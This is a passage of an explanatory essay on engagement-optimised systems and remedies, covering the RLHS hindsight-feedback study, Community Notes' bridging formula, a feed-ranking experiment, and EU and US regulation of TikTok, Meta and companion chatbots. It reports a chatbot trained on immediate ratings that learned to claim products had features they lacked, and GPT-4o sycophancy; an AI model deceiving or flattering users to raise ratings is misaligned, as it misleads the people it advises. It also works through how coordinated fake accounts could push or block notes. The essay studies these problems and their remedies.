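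### Asking again after the consequences

Many ratings are wrong because people give them too early. Someone who has just received confident shopping advice from a chatbot doesn't yet know whether the product will work as described. The rating reflects what the person expects, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making the person too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to collect the judgement later. They trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version:

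1. The chatbot sees the features of three products and answers questions from a simulated shopper, who can't see them.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A larger language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have the resolution the shopper needed.
4. The simulated shopper compares two such episodes and says which service was better.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely.

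For comparison, the researchers trained other models on judgements made before step 3. They also calculated each shopper's "true utility", which they did not use in training. It was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would give a utility of 0.8.

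With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both measures rose.

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with help from one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

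| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the first rating would have found no meaningful difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them.

The gap is convincingly large, but its precision is doubtful because the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, and the significance tests treat all 200 participants as independent. Still, the hindsight model did consistently better across the scenarios. Training with hindsight feedback on shopping alone also slightly reduced sycophancy on a separate test, from 0.685 in the original model to 0.667, while immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

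Simulated outcomes can work even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator doesn't read the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot can't raise its score by misleading it. But the simulator's mistakes still affect what the chatbot learns. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy will cure migraines, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that remedy.

A company could instead ask real users a few weeks after they received advice. Few would answer, and those with the worst outcomes might already have left. Others might defend a decision they can't undo. YouTube's surveys face less delay because they ask only whether a video was worth watching. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not suit decisions with complicated, long-term consequences. A user can tell within days whether a television was a good choice, but may need much longer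 to judge advice to leave a partner.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Later judgements still favour whatever the largest group of raters likes. Community Notes, a system on X, is designed to correct for this. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

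*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula at the centre of the system:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the rater term. It is higher for people who approve of most notes.
- i_n is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for everything else.
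- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without anyone labelling them as left or right. It adjusts all the values until its predictions come close to the actual ratings. Only the note term counts towards display. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, sets the threshold for "helpful" at 0.40 and for "not helpful" at −0.08. Notes in between need more ratings.

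In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is 0.4, all the rater terms are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1.

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 group | Helpful ratings from the −1 group | Overall approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
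| Note B | 22 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 84% | 0.44 | 0.04 | Helpful |
| Note C | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 10% | −0.30 | 0.02 | Not helpful |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for one group and 0 for the other:

0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.4 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5

Note A has the highest approval, but the formula attributes most of it to a shared viewpoint. X displays note B, which both groups liked.

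The real software also penalises large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the penalty is five times as large for rater and note terms as for viewpoints. The software therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where it can, which makes the threshold harder to reach. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also requires, among other conditions, a minimum number of helpful ratings and a viewpoint value between −0.5 and 0.5.

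**Accuracy.** The formula rewards agreement and does not check facts. Agreement is useful evidence of accuracy when people with different biases examine the same claim, but they can still share a mistake. The software also places everyone on a single line, which X says avoids fitting the model too closely to limited data. If people also disagree about something else, such as whether to trust doctors, a note that appeals to distrustful people in both parties can look like a consensus.

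A note appears only after enough people from both groups have rated it, and the post it corrects keeps spreading in the meantime. X also holds back some notes provisionally rated helpful to collect more ratings, which makes the result more stable but adds to the delay.

**Manipulation.** A group could create accounts that rate notes the way one side does, then use them to support a note from the other side. If 20 accounts in the −1 group rated note A as helpful, its note term would rise to 0.50 and X could display it. Blocking a note takes fewer accounts. Ten "not helpful" ratings from the −1 group would cut note B's term from 0.44 to about 0.33. These figures assume that the ratings don't change the accounts' inferred viewpoints. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, reports that X looks for cliques of accounts that rate together and predicts which notes may lose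 their status.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions. Few systems that rank feeds or train chatbots allow such a check.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes decides only which notes to display, but a platform could rank a whole feed in a similar way. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The five rankers:

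- moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion;
- did the same, and also moved down insults and moral outrage;
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- added posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties;
- added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Together, the rankers reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, equivalent to roughly two and a half years of its long-term growth. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but rose by 0.32 on X. A platform can therefore make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement.

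The effect on hostility is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. But all five rankers moved hostility in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size on the platform X.

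The ranker that chose posts for their appeal to both parties, the one closest to Community Notes, did not significantly reduce hostility on its own. The clearest reductions came from adding news and from combining constructive posts with less outrage. The experiment can't establish that these two work better than the others, because the differences between rankers may be due to chance.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant or may have displaced ones that users valued. The sample leaned Democratic, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The study also couldn't measure whether publishers would write less divisive posts if a whole platform changed its ranking.

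### Letting users choose

A company can offer settings instead of deciding for everyone which posts are constructive. People might choose a chronological feed, hide a topic or tell a chatbot to stop praising them. These choices are explicit, so the company doesn't have to infer people's preferences from clicks.

A setting helps only the people who use it. Suppose a setting raises the well-being of each person who uses it by 10 points. If 5% of users turn it on, average well-being across all users rises by 0.5 points. If the company makes it the default and 80% keep it, the average rises by 8 points.

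Good figures on how many people use such settings are scarce. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, 24% of participants were using X's chronological feed. That is a high share for an optional setting, but switching to the feed takes one tap and the participants had volunteered for a study. Fewer people probably use settings that interrupt them or take work to set up. In its case against TikTok, the European Commission found that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools and that parental controls required extra time and technical skill, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026).

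Low use doesn't show that people are content with the default, since many may not know the setting exists. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to change it, because someone who depends on a flattering chatbot has little reason to ask for a more critical one. Stated preferences are also biased. When Milli and colleagues reordered feeds by what people asked to see, the posts that dropped out were mostly attacks on the reader's own side.

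### Keeping some measures in reserve

Every remedy so far creates a new target for optimisation. Once a company trains a model on hindsight ratings or agreement across groups, a rise in that measure is no longer independent evidence that users are better off. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o and then to judge the result.

A company can choose a few measures in advance and keep them out of training and launch decisions. Liang and colleagues did this with true utility, so they could see that satisfied shoppers were buying the wrong products. Similarly, none of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was designed to improve users' answers to questions about their experience. Those answers showed a drawback that would not have appeared in the results for hostility and time spent.

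The reserved measure should come from a different kind of evidence than the training signal. If a company trains on thumbs ratings and reserves star ratings, flattery will probably raise both. The owner of a shopping assistant could instead reserve the rate of returned purchases. A holdout provides a comparison group for such measures.

A check helps only if the team acts on it, but if they do so often enough, they end up optimising for the check as well. Suppose a harmful version of the system has a 20% chance of passing a noisy well-being survey. If the team repeatedly adjusts and retests it, the chance that at least one of ten equally harmful versions passes is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

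The company should therefore look at the measure rarely, perhaps once a quarter, and give the results to people who don't run the product. If a result is bad, the company should investigate the cause rather than just try again to pass. If the team later starts using the measure to make decisions, the company needs a new one in reserve.

### The EU's case against TikTok

A company can abandon its own checks when they threaten growth, so lawmakers have begun to impose checks of their own. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to diligently assess the risks that their recommender systems create and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

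The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026:

- **February:** TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, which can encourage compulsive use.
- **July:** The findings concerned the protection of minors.
- **November:** TikTok had not properly dealt with "rabbit holes", in which its feed keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

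The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which is the feedback loop described earlier. The system can correctly predict that a depressed teenager will watch videos about despair, and still do harm by recommending them.

Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings from February "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. The findings don't establish a breach, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

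This process lets an outside regulator demand changes to the ranking, which academic researchers cannot do. But it is slow. By November 2026 the investigation had lasted two years and nine months, long enough for a large platform to run tens of thousands of A/B tests.

### US trials over social media design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms as a child. It was the first such case to reach trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July NewsRadio WFLA reported that both companies had appealed (*Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

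The Los Angeles test cases have not produced a second verdict. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that before each later trial, the companies settled or plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims. Snap made the latest settlement on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Thousands of lawsuits remain, including many from school districts.

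Settlements compensate some of the people who sued, but they also keep executives from testifying and internal documents from becoming public. Outside researchers then lose a chance to see experiments that only the companies could run.

Meta's largest settlement, in August, was with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled less than ten days into a federal trial and admitted no wrongdoing. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* puts the guaranteed payments at about $12.7 billion over ten years, with another $5.3 billion depending on what rival platforms do. The deal still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

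For users under 18, the main changes are:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend;
- no access to most features from midnight to 6 a.m. by default;
- reminders to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use;
- hidden counts of likes and reactions by default.

The time limit constrains engagement because ranking cannot keep a teenager scrolling past two hours without a parent's permission. Meta can still use personalised ranking within those two hours. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed or turn off autoplay, but the settlement makes neither the default. It therefore changes the defaults for how long teenagers use the apps more than for what they see.

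The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) quotes Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial. He praised the age-check rules because they include outside audits and measurable goals, but objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. A company that defines harm can choose a measure of it on which its products already do well.

### New rules for companion chatbots

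The lawsuits over GPT-4o have not yet settled how far existing law covers chatbots, but some US states have written new rules. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a package on children's use of the internet, including Adam's Law, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the law's default settings for children, which limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, stop the chatbot from remembering past conversations. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings.

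An operator that admits children must also assess the risks before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. If a company updates its model every few hours or days, its obligations will depend largely on whether many small updates together count as substantial.

New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that will bar operators from offering minors 12 kinds of unsafe feature from 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists flattery or sycophancy among them, along with optimising engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safety guardrails. In effect, a company may pursue engagement only while its safety limits hold.

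The New York law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so regulators or courts will have to decide when ordinary encouragement becomes a violation. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) says the state attorney general can write further rules and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but individuals can't sue under the law. Companies could prepare by running the kind of direct sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

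Both laws depend on knowing who is a child, and neither gives adults the same protection. In California, an operator that doesn't check users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. Where those protections don't apply, an adult who has come to depend on a chatbot can use it for as long as they like.
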